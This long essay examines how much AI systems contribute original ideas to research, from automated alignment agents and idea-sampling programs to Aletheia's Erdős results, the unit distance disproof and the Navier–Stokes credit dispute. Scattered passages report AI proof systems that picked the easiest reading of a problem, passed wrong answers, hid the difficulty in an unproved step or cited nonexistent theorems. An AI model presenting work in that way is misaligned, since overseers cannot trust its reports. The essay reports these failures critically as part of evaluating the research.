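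A second experiment gives better evidence on whether the agents needed human ideas. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a researcher's idea, chosen without hindsight about what would work, and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. Both groups reached similar scores, and any effect of the researchers' ideas was too small to detect. However, the agents could abandon the human idea after a fair try, and both groups had read the same survey of human research. The result therefore shows that a researcher's choice of starting point added little, but not that the agents could have managed without any human ideas.

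The agents' own choices weren't very original. Of their methods for stopping the small model from agreeing with false beliefs, 98% trained it on its own better answers, building on a published approach. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that a model judged sufficiently novel, the winning method's novelty score for this failure rose from 39 to 64, compared with 36 for the human ideas. The more novel method did at least as well on the main score, but worse in open-ended conversations designed to provoke the bad behaviour. For another failure, seeking power, the more novel method did much better in those conversations. A general instruction can therefore lead agents to more novel methods, but those methods aren't reliably better.

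### Searching where researchers don't look

A separate program can also supply the unusual combination for the model to develop. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) looked for ideas that, like Swanson's, make sense but that few researchers are in a position to have.

They reduced 16,068 papers about language models to 273 recurring building blocks, such as a training technique or a way of testing a model. One small network learned which blocks tend to appear together in a paper, which gives a score for coherence. Another learned which blocks belong together in a researcher's work, to estimate whether a group of existing authors could easily propose a combination. A program then scored all 3.35 million possible sets of three:

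score = (1 − β) × coherence + β × unavailability

A β of 0 picks the combinations most like existing papers, and a β of 1 picks those furthest from any group of authors. Artiles and colleagues used 0.7 and had Claude Opus 4.7 write up the top 300 as research ideas. They compared these with combinations that Claude and Gemini chose from the same list, and with random ones. To measure variety, they calculated an effective number of distinct ideas, which falls as ideas share more blocks:

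| How the 300 combinations were chosen | Effective number of distinct ideas | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling program | 225 | 4.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in one request | 198 | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, in one request | 183 | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, in separate requests | 97 | 3.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in separate requests | 57 | 4.03 |
| At random | 250 | 3.75 |

Asking Claude for all the combinations at once more than tripled their variety, so most of its narrowness was part of the elicitation gap. The ratings are weak evidence of quality because they cover only ten ideas per method, with one rater for each. Claude also wrote up every idea, which may be why even random combinations were rated fairly well. After an automated system ran small experiments on the ideas, a model judge ranked the random ones last by a wide margin. As with Si and colleagues' proposals, testing the ideas revealed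 weaknesses that weren't apparent in the write-ups.

The automated research also shifted Claude's ideas back towards interpreting models' internals, a subject Claude often chooses. Only two of its ten initial ideas were about this, but eight of the ten final reports were. None of the sampling program's ideas shifted towards it.

Artiles and colleagues also ran a backtest in which they built everything from papers published before 2025. With β at 0, the top 10,000 of 1.14 million combinations included 762 of the 2,424 that appeared in 2025 papers, about 36 times as many as expected by chance. Most of the 762 had already appeared in earlier papers. Among combinations that no earlier paper had contained, the program found 29, compared with 12 expected by chance. That rose to 40 with β at 0.4, then fell to 16 at 0.6, close to the setting used to generate ideas. This leaves little evidence that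 combinations few researchers would think of are good, though the low count may only mean that they take longer than a year to appear. Two of the authors co-founded a company that sells research-discovery tools.

### Before there is a question

All these systems start with at least a topic, a list of concepts or a goal. Yu and Qiu (2026), in *More Than Can Be Said*, study an earlier stage, when a researcher has only a sense that something is wrong. Their system, InciteResearch, asks questions to find out what bothers the researcher, then lists the hidden assumptions behind the problem. It rates how feasible and how novel it would be to drop each assumption, multiplies the two ratings, and picks the assumption with the highest score. It then checks whether the proposed method follows from the new way of seeing the problem.

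Yu and Qiu tested the system on 52 vague remarks in four scientific fields. One remark, for a project on extreme weather, described only luggage that wouldn't fit until someone rearranged it. Compared with a direct prompt, the system raised the proposals' average novelty score from 3.67 to 4.25 and their average impact score from 3.81 to 4.40. Nobody has carried out the proposed ideas, however, and untested ideas like these misled reviewers in 2024. A model drafted the remarks before people refined them, so the test doesn't show how well the system works with a scientist's real hunch.

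Yu and Qiu see the final proposal as a clearer form of what the researcher may already know. If so, the system would be drawing out the researcher's own latent knowledge, and its success would be little evidence of whether a model can find a worthwhile question alone.

### What a measurable goal changes

Opus 4.8 did the research for both Kirgis and colleagues and Chen and colleagues, so a difference between models can't explain why one project failed and the other succeeded. The projects differed in their harnesses, in the difficulty of their tasks, and in who decided how to judge the ideas. People had chosen the failures and the tests for Chen and colleagues' agents, so the agents didn't have to decide what counted as success. A bad method took half an hour to try and got a low score, and the next attempt could build on the best one so far. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to design the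 tests of their own ideas, and a weak test can eliminate a good idea without anyone noticing.

Repeated attempts produced better methods when agents had a score to aim for, and more cautious papers when they didn't. The agents with a score still mostly stayed close to published approaches. Better prompts and sampling made ideas for open questions more varied, and reviewers in some tests found them more novel, but only experiments could show whether the ideas were good.

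A score is useful only if it measures the right thing. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that research on hard-to-supervise tasks could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to failures that existing tests can measure.

Researchers could use one of Kirgis and colleagues' questions to compare agents that are given a test of their ideas with agents that aren't. They could collect real tables in which the data are known to have changed, hide some of them from the agents, and score each detector on how well it finds the changes. One group of agents would see the score after each attempt, and the other would get only the question. If the first group found a good detector and the second didn't, the agents had lacked a reliable test of their ideas. If both groups failed, the score wasn't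 enough, and the agents may have lacked the idea itself. Whoever built the test would deserve some of the credit for a detector that worked, because they would have supplied part of the judgement.

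## How can one establish who supplied an idea?

Credit is hard to assign afterwards, as RAND predicted, partly because a discovery takes several contributions, which can come from different people or systems:

- choosing the problem;
- suggesting an approach;
- taking the decisive step, or key idea, without which routine work would not have reached the result;
- carrying out the work;
- recognising that a result is worth keeping;
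- checking that it is right.

Swanson did nearly all of this himself for fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome, but the researchers in Albany did the checking. The division of work varies more with AI systems. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) describes several papers that mathematicians produced with Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent that writes proofs, checks them for errors and revises them. One paper calculates constants in arithmetic geometry called eigenweights. Another proves inequalities about independent sets, which are sets of points on a network that include no two neighbours.

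| Contribution | Eigenweights | Independent sets |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | People | People |
| Suggesting an approach | Aletheia | Aletheia |
| Decisive step | Aletheia | Aletheia |
| Carrying it out | Aletheia | People |
| Recognising success | Aletheia's checker, then people | People, who tried several models and found only Aletheia's answer useful |
| Checking | People, who take responsibility for the paper | People |

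For the second paper, Aletheia reversed an assistant's usual role by outlining a strategy and leaving the mathematicians to work out the details. They sometimes kept only its statements and proved them in their own way.

### Reading the record

If people save every message, anyone can look up where an idea first appeared. For the eigenweights paper, those messages are nearly enough to establish who supplied the idea. In their messages, the humans asked for the constants for three types of group, one after another, and suggested no method. The method first appears in Aletheia's answer.

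Another of the team's records is harder to interpret. Aletheia had solved Erdős problem 1051, which concerns a series built from products of two consecutive terms in a sequence. The mathematicians extended the result to products of longer runs of terms, then asked Gemini Deep Think, the model behind Aletheia, for a "meaningful, interesting generalization". The model proposed raising each term to its own power and gave a rough argument. The mathematicians weakened one of the conditions and proved the final theorem.

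The powers first appear in the model's answer, but people had just shown it the kind of extension they wanted. To find out how much the prompt implied, researchers could show the same messages to specialists who don't know the answer and count how many suggest the same idea.

A record also leaves out what happened before anyone started typing. A mathematician may have heard the idea from a colleague and turned it into a question, or a model may have learned it in training. Feng and colleagues searched Aletheia's reasoning logs to check that it hadn't taken certain solutions directly from published papers. They warn that it could still have absorbed them during training, which they call "subconscious plagiarism".

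### Replaying the work without the person

To test whether the person's messages were needed, researchers can run a replay, in which they give the same model the original problem without the person's later messages and measure how often it still succeeds. Unlike the hints in most hint experiments, these messages were written before the answer was known, so hindsight could not have shaped them.

The main limitation is the number of replays needed. If ten replays all fail, the model's true success rate could still be as high as 26%. It takes 29 failures in a row to be 95% confident that the rate is below 10%. ProofCouncil cost an average of $319 per problem in the June round of First Proof, and at that price 29 replays of one discovery would cost about $9,200.

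Researchers may also be unsure what to replay, because later messages respond to answers that the model may not give the second time. They could replace each message with a neutral "continue", but some of the help may have been choosing between attempts, as in the dispute over OpenAI's expert feedback in First Proof. A fair replay would have to make the model choose between its own attempts.

The model must also be the one used in the original work, and it must not have access to the finished result. Companies replace models quickly, and a newer model's training data may include the paper. By the time Feng and colleagues published in February 2026, Google already had a substantially stronger base model than the one Aletheia used on the Erdős problems.

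They did run a different kind of replay, keeping the human prompts but replacing Aletheia with Deep Think on the same base model. Deep Think solved 8 of the 13 Erdős problems that Aletheia had solved, using about twice as much computation. It also reproduced the AI's contribution to three of five papers, although one exchange was "too messy to replicate exactly". For the independent sets paper, it failed on the prompt that had led Aletheia to the crucial outline. This is evidence that Aletheia's harness helped, but it doesn't show whether the model needed the human prompts.

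### Searching the earlier literature

A person and a model can also both think an idea is new when someone published it decades ago. In December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems that a public database listed as open. It returned 212 possible solutions, and mathematicians judged that 13 of them correctly answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. In five of these 13 cases, Aletheia had found a published solution. In four others, it worked out a solution that people then found in earlier work. It seemed to have done something new on the remaining four problems, though it solved two of them only in part.

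These earlier solutions were easy to miss. A 1981 paper answered problem 1089 in a passing remark, apparently without its authors realising that Erdős had asked the question. Problem 397 was nearly identical to one from a 2012 selection test for China's International Mathematical Olympiad team. The researchers also classified problem 935 inconsistently, listing it as a rediscovery in one place and as one of Aletheia's new solutions in another.

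A search that finds nothing can't prove that an idea is new. Feng and colleagues call their classification "at best, an upper bound on novelty". Finding an earlier source doesn't prove that the model copied it either, because two people can have the same simple idea independently. But it does show that neither the person nor the model had the idea first.

### Levels of autonomy

To make claims about AI in mathematics easier to compare, Feng and colleagues proposed rating each result on two scales, modelled on the levels used for self-driving cars. One scale measures autonomy:

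| Level | Definition | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| H, primarily human | People produce the core mathematics. Any AI contribution is minor, such as a literature search, a basic calculation or a routine proof that the author could have written. | A paper on the speed of an algorithm |
| C, collaboration | People and AI both contribute something essential. | Independent sets; the generalisation of problem 1051 |
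| A, essentially autonomous | AI produces all the core mathematics without essential human intervention. People remain responsible for the paper. | Eigenweights; the original problem 1051 |

The other scale measures significance. A level 0 result suits a student exercise or a contest, and a level 1 result is new but too slight for a professional paper. Level 2 is publishable in a good journal, level 3 belongs in one of the top five general mathematics journals, and level 4 is a landmark of its generation. They rated the eigenweights paper A2 and the solution to problem 1051 A1, and put none of their results above level 2.

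The autonomy levels depend on who produced the mathematics, not on whose help was necessary. If talking to a model leads a mathematician to the key idea but the model contributes no mathematics, the result is level H, even if the research might not have happened without the model. Similarly, a person who only poses the right question gets no credit on this scale, so the result can still be level A.

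Results with opposite divisions of labour can also receive the same letter. Aletheia planned the independent sets proof and people carried it out, while people did most of the work of generalising problem 1051, but both results are level C. Feng and colleagues therefore also propose a human-AI interaction card, a short table listing the person's prompts and the system's outputs in order. For results at levels C and A, they suggest that authors publish at least the raw prompts and outputs containing the AI's essential new insights.

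Cards would make claims much easier to check, but an author still decides what counts as essential. A card for a successful result also doesn't show how many other problems the AI failed to solve. The eigenweights and independent sets papers came from a wider test in which the AI made no progress on most problems. The incentives are also unusual, because the team rated its own product and, as it notes, mathematicians can gain publicity by overstating AI's contribution to their work.

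### Anthropic's index

Anthropic has tried to measure AI's role across a whole company with its R&D Automation Index, which uses Epoch AI's scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, the model "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

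A task can count as one that Claude led even if a high-level prompt named the problem, the approach and the decisive step, so the 26% is not Claude's share of the ideas. Only AL5 requires the system to identify the problem itself.

The rating method adds more uncertainty, because Anthropic had its own models rate the work from internal records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that no standard method exists. If the models applied the same standards to both months, the rise is more trustworthy than the 26% figure.

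METR has since examined Anthropic's research from the inside. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that over 11 weeks METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, largely as an assistant to human researchers, who remained in control. Employees using the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. This estimate may be inaccurate because it depends on employees imagining how they would work without the model.

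Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### Dividing the credit

A Shapley split could divide credit between a person and a model if researchers could measure how often each succeeds alone and how often they succeed together. It calculates how much each party adds to the success rate when it joins first and when it joins second, then averages the two.

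In an invented example, the model alone solves a problem 10% of the time, the person alone never does, and together they succeed 60% of the time. If the model joins first, it adds 10 percentage points and the person adds 50. If the person joins first, the person adds nothing and the model adds 60. Averaged over the two orders, the model's share is (10 + 60) / 2 = 35 points and the person's is (50 + 0) / 2 = 25.

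| Model alone (invented figures) | Person alone | Together | Model's share | Person's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 60% | 35 points | 25 points |
| 10% | 20% | 60% | 25 points | 35 points |
| 40% | 0% | 60% | 50 points | 10 points |

In the second row, the person would have succeeded alone 20% of the time, so the person's and the model's shares are reversed. In the third, someone has found a harness that raises the model's unaided success rate to 40%, and the person's share falls to 10 points. The conversation that produced the discovery could be identical in all three cases. Credit depends on what would have happened otherwise, which researchers rarely measure. A typical success story shows only that a person and a model succeeded together once.

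The split is also partly a convention. In the first row, 50 of the 60 points exist only because both parties took part, and the formula divides those 50 equally. Equal division is reasonable, but it isn't evidence about who had the idea. The shares are averages over many attempts, so in a particular successful attempt the key idea may have come entirely from one side.

The person's solo success rate is especially hard to measure, because someone who has learned the answer can't attempt the problem again without knowing it. Researchers could randomly assign similar mathematicians to work with or without the model, but they can't make that comparison for a discovery that has already happened.

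Sometimes the history of a result partly shows what people could have done without the AI. The paper on the speed of an algorithm depended on a fact about numbers, and the mathematician Carlo Pagano proved a version of it that was good enough for the purpose. Several of his colleagues found variants of his argument. Aletheia then found a tighter bound than any of them, and the paper used it. People could have proved that the algorithm is fast without Aletheia, which supports the paper's H rating, but Aletheia deserves much more credit if the goal was to find the best bound.

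### Does a discoverer have to understand?

Some philosophers think AI systems cannot make discoveries, however much they contribute, because they lack the necessary mental abilities. Duede and Friedman (2025), in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, call this the Cognitivist view and argue against it. Its supporters hold that a discoverer needs some combination of competence in the field, awareness of the limits of that competence, and general knowledge of the subject. This explains why we credit the palaeontologists who searched for and found Tiktaalik, a fossil link between fish and land animals, with a discovery, but not the farmers who hit pieces of China's Terracotta Army while digging a well.

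Duede and Friedman answer with the case of Jocelyn Bell Burnell. In 1967, as a second-year doctoral student, she noticed a regular pattern of "scruff" in recordings from a radio telescope. She couldn't explain it, but she kept collecting data, and other astronomers helped establish that it came from a new kind of object, a pulsar. People rightly say that she discovered pulsars. On their account, a discoverer is someone or something that succeeds in revealing a gap in knowledge, as she did, or in bridging one, as the palaeontologists did. Whether an AI system has made a discovery is then a separate question from whether it understands its result.

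Duede and Friedman's main AI example is a 2024 system that searched for better rules for packing items that arrive one at a time into as few bins as possible. A language model wrote candidate rules as short programs, a separate program scored them on test items, and the best went back to the model for improvement. After about a million rounds, the system had found a new rule that packed items tightly but avoided leaving small, useless gaps. Duede and Friedman credit the system with the discovery, though they don't claim that it is a scientist or deserves a prize.

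A Cognitivist could reply that Bell Burnell did show competence, since she knew what normal recordings looked like and decided to follow up an odd one. The argument also depends heavily on the word "succeeds". Duede and Friedman say that a boy who fell through a hole into Nero's buried palace discovered nothing, because falling by accident doesn't count as succeeding in revealing a gap. But chance also played a part in the bin-packing search, and people wrote the scoring program that picked out the good results.

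Some scientists also objected that a discoverer needs standing in the scientific community, for example as someone others can trust and question. Duede and Friedman concede that most current AI systems lack this standing, but regard it as a social barrier that could change. They point to Ignaz Semmelweis, whose colleagues rejected his discovery that hand-washing prevented deaths in maternity wards.

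The case for crediting the bin-packing system also relies on the claim that its human designers "could not have gotten there alone". Mathematicians knew that better rules must exist and hadn't found them, which is some evidence for the claim. But it doesn't show what the same people would have found with the scoring program and a conventional search method without a language model.

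## Who supplied the key ideas in AI-assisted mathematics?

Google DeepMind ran Aletheia on 700 supposedly open Erdős problems and counted the failures as well as the successes. This makes the run a better starting point than the usual public reports of AI discoveries in mathematics, which cover one success at a time.

### 700 problems, four new answers

Aletheia's own checker passed 212 answers. Feng and colleagues report what mathematicians made of them:

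| Verdict | Answers |
|---|---|
| Too ambiguous to grade | 12 |
| Wrong | 137 |
| Correct, but not an answer to what Erdős meant | 50 |
| Correct, and Aletheia had found it in published work | 5 |
| Correct, worked out by Aletheia but already published | 4 |
| Correct and apparently new | 4 |

Nearly two-thirds of Aletheia's answers that passed the checker were wrong. Another 50 solved an easier question than Erdős intended because the wording was loose or faulty, and Aletheia tended to choose the easiest reading.

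The number of new solutions also fell from nine as the team investigated further. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) reported five in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, then cut the number to four within two weeks. Searching the literature took them longer than checking the proofs. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate, because the 13 include answers that Aletheia only looked up and some of the 700 problems were never open.

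Nobody gave Aletheia a method for the four new solutions, but much of the mathematics came from earlier work. Problem 652 followed immediately from published results. For problem 1051, Aletheia discarded the start of an infinite series and applied a classical test, Mahler's criterion, to prove that the sum is irrational if its terms shrink fast enough. The team couldn't trace that argument to a particular source. A system described in *LeanMarathon* (2026) later wrote out the proof in Lean. In the team's view, none of the four solutions would make a research paper, and the problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than hard.

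Other models' early successes were similar. Kevin Barreto, who contributed to GPT-5.2 Pro's solutions to four other Erdős problems, stresses that the arguments closely follow human ones. Three of the arguments seem to draw on work by the mathematician Carl Pomerance.

### Nine proofs in Lean

Google DeepMind's later system, AlphaProof Nexus, has Gemini write its proofs in Lean. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran it on all 353 Erdős problems that already had a Lean version. It solved nine (2.5%), at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem.

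Two of the nine problems date from 1970. One is to find an infinite set of whole numbers that is not too thinly spread and in which no member divides the sum of two larger members. AlphaProof Nexus built such a set in widely separated blocks. The Chinese remainder theorem and the known properties of sets without evenly spaced triples that it used were standard tools, but the system chose how to combine them.

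Lean checks that a proof is correct, but not that the statement being proved matches the intended question. On two problems, the system first proved a statement that used the wrong meaning of "density". After seeing these proofs, people corrected the wording, and the system solved the corrected versions. Their corrections were a real contribution, but they didn't suggest a method.

A much simpler agent, in which Gemini tries proofs and reads Lean's error messages, also solved all nine, though it cost more on the harder ones. So the ideas didn't come from the more elaborate software. The team tested the simple agent only on problems that the full system had solved, so the two might differ on the other 344. When the full system failed, it often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved step that restated the problem. It sometimes relied on theorems that don't exist.

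Credit was harder to divide on a problem from the mathematician Ben Green's list, which asks whether two collections of functions are the same. The proof system solved a version with real numbers, but Green had meant complex numbers. A numerical search then found a possible counterexample, the team stated it in Lean, and the system proved that it worked. Finding the counterexample was arguably the decisive step, which the proof system did not do.

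### The unit distance problem

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture by Erdős about distances in the plane. The problem was far harder than those Aletheia had solved. Noga Alon thinks it fair to say that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about it.

Take n points in the plane and count the pairs that are exactly one unit apart. How large can that number be? A square grid does surprisingly well. Since 65 equals 1² + 8² and also 4² + 7², a point deep inside a grid has 16 others at distance √65, and shrinking the grid turns all these distances into 1. Numbers with more representations of this kind do better still. In 1946, Erdős used them to get at least

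n^(1 + c/log log n)

unit distances, for some constant c above zero. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that this would happen for every arrangement of points. The best proven upper limit, from 1984, is a constant times n^(4/3).

OpenAI's model proved that for some fixed ε > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+ε) unit distances. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) checked the proof and published a shorter version with their comments in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*.

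Erdős's grid consists of the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with the integers of much larger number systems called number fields. In the fields it used, each integer corresponds to a list of f complex numbers, so the integers form a grid in a space with f complex coordinates. The construction then goes like this:

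1. Choose a type of field, called a CM field, in which any number with absolute value 1 in one coordinate has absolute value 1 in all of them.
2. Choose t small primes, each of which splits into f pairs of factors in the field. Taking one factor from every pair gives 2^(tf) possible products. These products fall into a limited number of classes, so many must share a class, and comparing those yields many numbers with absolute value 1.
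3. Take all the grid points in a bounded region, on a grid fine enough to include those numbers, and keep only one coordinate of each. A single complex coordinate is a point in the plane. Adding a number from step 2 moves a point by exactly one unit, and enough of the moved points stay inside the region to give many unit distances.
4. Let f grow while the primes stay the same.

The resulting set has at most A^f points and at least B^f unit distances, where A and B don't depend on f. If B is larger than A, a set of n points has at least n^(log B / log A) unit distances, with a fixed exponent greater than 1. This requires a sequence of ever larger fields in which the chosen primes keep splitting and the number of classes doesn't grow too fast, and number theorists already knew how to build such a sequence.

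### Known tools in a new place

Nearly every part of the construction has a precedent:

| Part | Earlier work |
|---|---|
| Getting unit distances from a grid of algebraic integers | Erdős's own grid is the simplest case |
| Finding useful numbers by sorting products into classes | Ellenberg and Venkatesh, after a suggestion by Michel and Soundararajan |
| Infinite sequences of suitable fields | Golod and Shafarevich |
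| Making chosen primes split in all of them | Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna |
| Using such fields to build good high-dimensional grids | Lenstra, and Litsyn and Tsfasman, for codes and sphere packing |
| Letting the size of the field grow in this planar problem | None that Alon and colleagues identify |

The last row was the key idea. Erdős had kept the field fixed and used more and more primes, while the model kept the primes fixed and used bigger and bigger fields. Will Sawin of the group explains that people would have missed this because nothing suggests that bigger fields would help. Replacing the Gaussian integers with any other fixed field and taking larger and larger regions gives Erdős's old bound again. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample using fields of limited size. He had thought of using growing fields but found them "very scary" to work with.

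So the model combined known tools and did not create a new method that opens up other problems in geometry, which Thomas Bloom thinks may disappoint some geometers. But choosing those tools was the hard part. Bloom notes that a person would have needed to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove something Erdős believed, think that other number fields were worth exploring, and know the relevant theory. The model's discovery is the same kind as Swanson's with fish oil, but on a much more difficult subject.

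Melanie Matchett Wood thinks the experts in the group would have found a counterexample if someone had brought them together to look for one, but that nobody had a reason to do so. If she is right, people had the necessary knowledge but lacked direction, and Gwern and others suspect the same of models.

### How much could a prompt have given away?

According to Sawin's *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026), Lijie Chen of OpenAI ran the model, and his colleagues Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked the result. Alon and colleagues write that the model produced the mathematics "in one shot" and that people then used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to improve the presentation. Their paper quotes the model's reasoning but not the prompt.

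The wording of the prompt matters because of an argument by Timothy Gowers, one of the mathematicians in the group. He proposes measuring the difficulty of a proof by the shortest series of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it. If the hints take k bits and the expert then needs time t, the difficulty is roughly 2^k + t, since an expert without the hints could try every possible k-bit hint. His first hint for this problem is to look for a counterexample. Gowers counts this as more than one bit because most experts believed the conjecture. For an expert who gave it a 95% chance of being true (an invented figure), learning that it was false would provide log₂(1/0.05), or about 4.3 bits.

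Gowers thinks an expert could get quite far from there by treating Erdős's grid as an algebraic object and generalising it. Sawin told him that a hint to try fields of increasing size while keeping the primes small would also have helped a lot. Gowers judges the whole series of hints to be fairly short, even with some further ones. He guesses that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's celebrated proof on a related problem, the number of different distances among n points, would have needed much longer hints.

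The model's reasoning shows that it found the larger hint itself. It noted that the best arrangements might need algebraic numbers of enormous degree, considered whether this could be a source of counterexamples, and concluded, "Number fields deserve a closer look." Arul Shankar reports that it went through ideas from many areas of mathematics, then worked quite methodically once it reached the crucial one. He adds that it spent most of its effort looking for a counterexample, which he sees as a sign of good intuition, a willingness to try long shots or a taste for constructions. That inference holds only if the prompt was neutral, because a request to disprove the conjecture would have supplied Gowers's first hint, though not the construction.

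Gowers says this was the first famous open problem, at least in his circles, that AI had solved without human intervention after receiving it. He would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, "without any hesitation". But he was relieved that it was a disproof, because he could imagine a model finding a counterexample without deep insight, by trying many things and getting lucky. He didn't claim that this had happened. Daniel Litt, whom OpenAI asked to check the proof, called it the first autonomous AI result that he found exciting in itself and not just as a sign of what was coming. He compared the problem to a few other well-known ones that turned out to have short, clever solutions, and suspects that specialisation has led mathematicians to miss some good results.

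Days later, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos model had independently found a slightly weaker disproof. By then the conjecture was publicly known to be false, so anyone setting up such a run could have unintentionally hinted this to the model.

People quickly improved the result. The simplified version by Alon and colleagues gave an exponent of about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Sawin raised it to 1.014 with the same basic strategy, by counting classes more efficiently and by letting the primes split less completely, which makes suitable fields easier to find. With his exponent, the guaranteed number of unit distances per point doubles whenever the number of points grows by a factor of about 2 × 10²¹. With the earlier exponent, that factor has more than 10³⁶ digits. The model supplied the idea that disproved the conjecture, and Sawin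 showed that the idea could give a much stronger bound than the first proofs did.

### A counterexample anyone can check

The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, is about maps that move points using polynomials. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches volume near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first, so no two points can land in the same place.

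On 19 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions that he had found with Claude Fable 5. A news headline that Adamczewski and Bloom cite quotes his social media post: "hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx". *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) gives the map, which sends (x, y, z) to the point with coordinates

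f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends the three points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). A reader can confirm this in a few minutes. A computer check in Isabelle, a program similar to Lean, followed within a day. The two-dimensional case, which experts care about most, is still open.

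The formula doesn't show who had the idea, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* doesn't report what Alpöge told the model. He might have only asked it to disprove the conjecture, or he might have told it which kinds of map to try. Until the prompts are available, this case can't count as evidence for or against the need for human ideas.

The explanation came afterwards. Gao (2026) reports in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* that a mathematician named Gallagher found an infinite family of counterexamples the next day, and that David Speyer explained their geometry three days after that: the map sweeps out the tangent lines of a curve. Gao extended this to higher dimensions, crediting himself with the main idea and Claude Fable 5 with help on the proofs. Van den Essen (2026) set out a simpler route in *An elementary way to find a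 counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. A model could have started from the geometric picture or found the formula by searching without it, and only a record of its reasoning would show which.

Alpöge's name is on several of the year's other results with Claude. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* lists Hadamard matrices (square grids of 1s and −1s with mutually perpendicular rows) in twelve sizes that nobody had constructed before, a proposed solution to a 1947 question about the six-dimensional sphere, and, on 20 November, a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis. If a simple request were enough to produce such results, we would expect them to come from many different users. Instead, they cluster around one mathematician, which suggests that his choices or guidance mattered, but he may also have had earlier access to stronger models and more computation than most people.

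### A user who could not have helped

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) recounts a different case, in which the prompt is known. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that a staff member with no mathematical training had asked an unreleased Claude model to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, from 1859, says that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line. These zeros are closely tied to the prime numbers.

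An AI model proved that more than 66% of the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on the critical line, up from a previous best of about 42%. It did not prove the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all of them do. According to the published account, the model generated over 600 initial ideas and coordinated about 60 copies of itself. Mathematicians then condensed the argument, reviewers checked it for gaps, and a version in the proof-checking language Lean followed. Someone later proved the same figure independently by another method.

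This is some of the best evidence that a model can supply a key idea without an expert's hint, because the user had none to give. The model also chose the partial result on its own, so it helped choose the problem. But Anthropic sells the model and wrote the account, and it isn't clear how many similar requests failed.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids such as water and air. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth a million dollars, is to determine whether a smooth flow can break down in finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had proved in 88 hours that it can break down if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. As *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) states the theorem, the fluid starts at rest and its energy stays bounded, but its highest speed grows without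 limit as time approaches a fixed moment. The official problem allows a proof of breakdown to use such a force, though most people have the version without a force in mind.

Gusev and Bernal Neira describe earlier work towards this result by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who produced breakdowns in fluids by applying a rough, irregular force. Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge spent about a year extending this work to smooth forces, with help from Claude and Codex. They had proofs for two related systems of equations by mid-August and posted them on 7 September, the day before OpenAI's announcement. They held back a result on a version of Navier–Stokes with weaker viscosity because they hadn't finished checking it.

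Buckmaster says that OpenAI began its run after word of their progress had reached the company. OpenAI says that its investigation ruled out any influence from his Codex prompts. Both statements could be true, because a company that heard smooth forces worked for related equations would learn which problem to attack and that an attack might succeed, even if nobody there saw any of the mathematics. Researchers raised a similar concern about OpenAI's ten results in August, suggesting that key ideas might have come from their own unpublished work.

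Writing and checking the Lean version took another 17 hours, so OpenAI's agents must have started by about 4 September. Buckmaster and Alpöge posted their proofs three days later, which means the agents can't have started from those, but they could still have started from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published work or from instructions based on what the company had heard.

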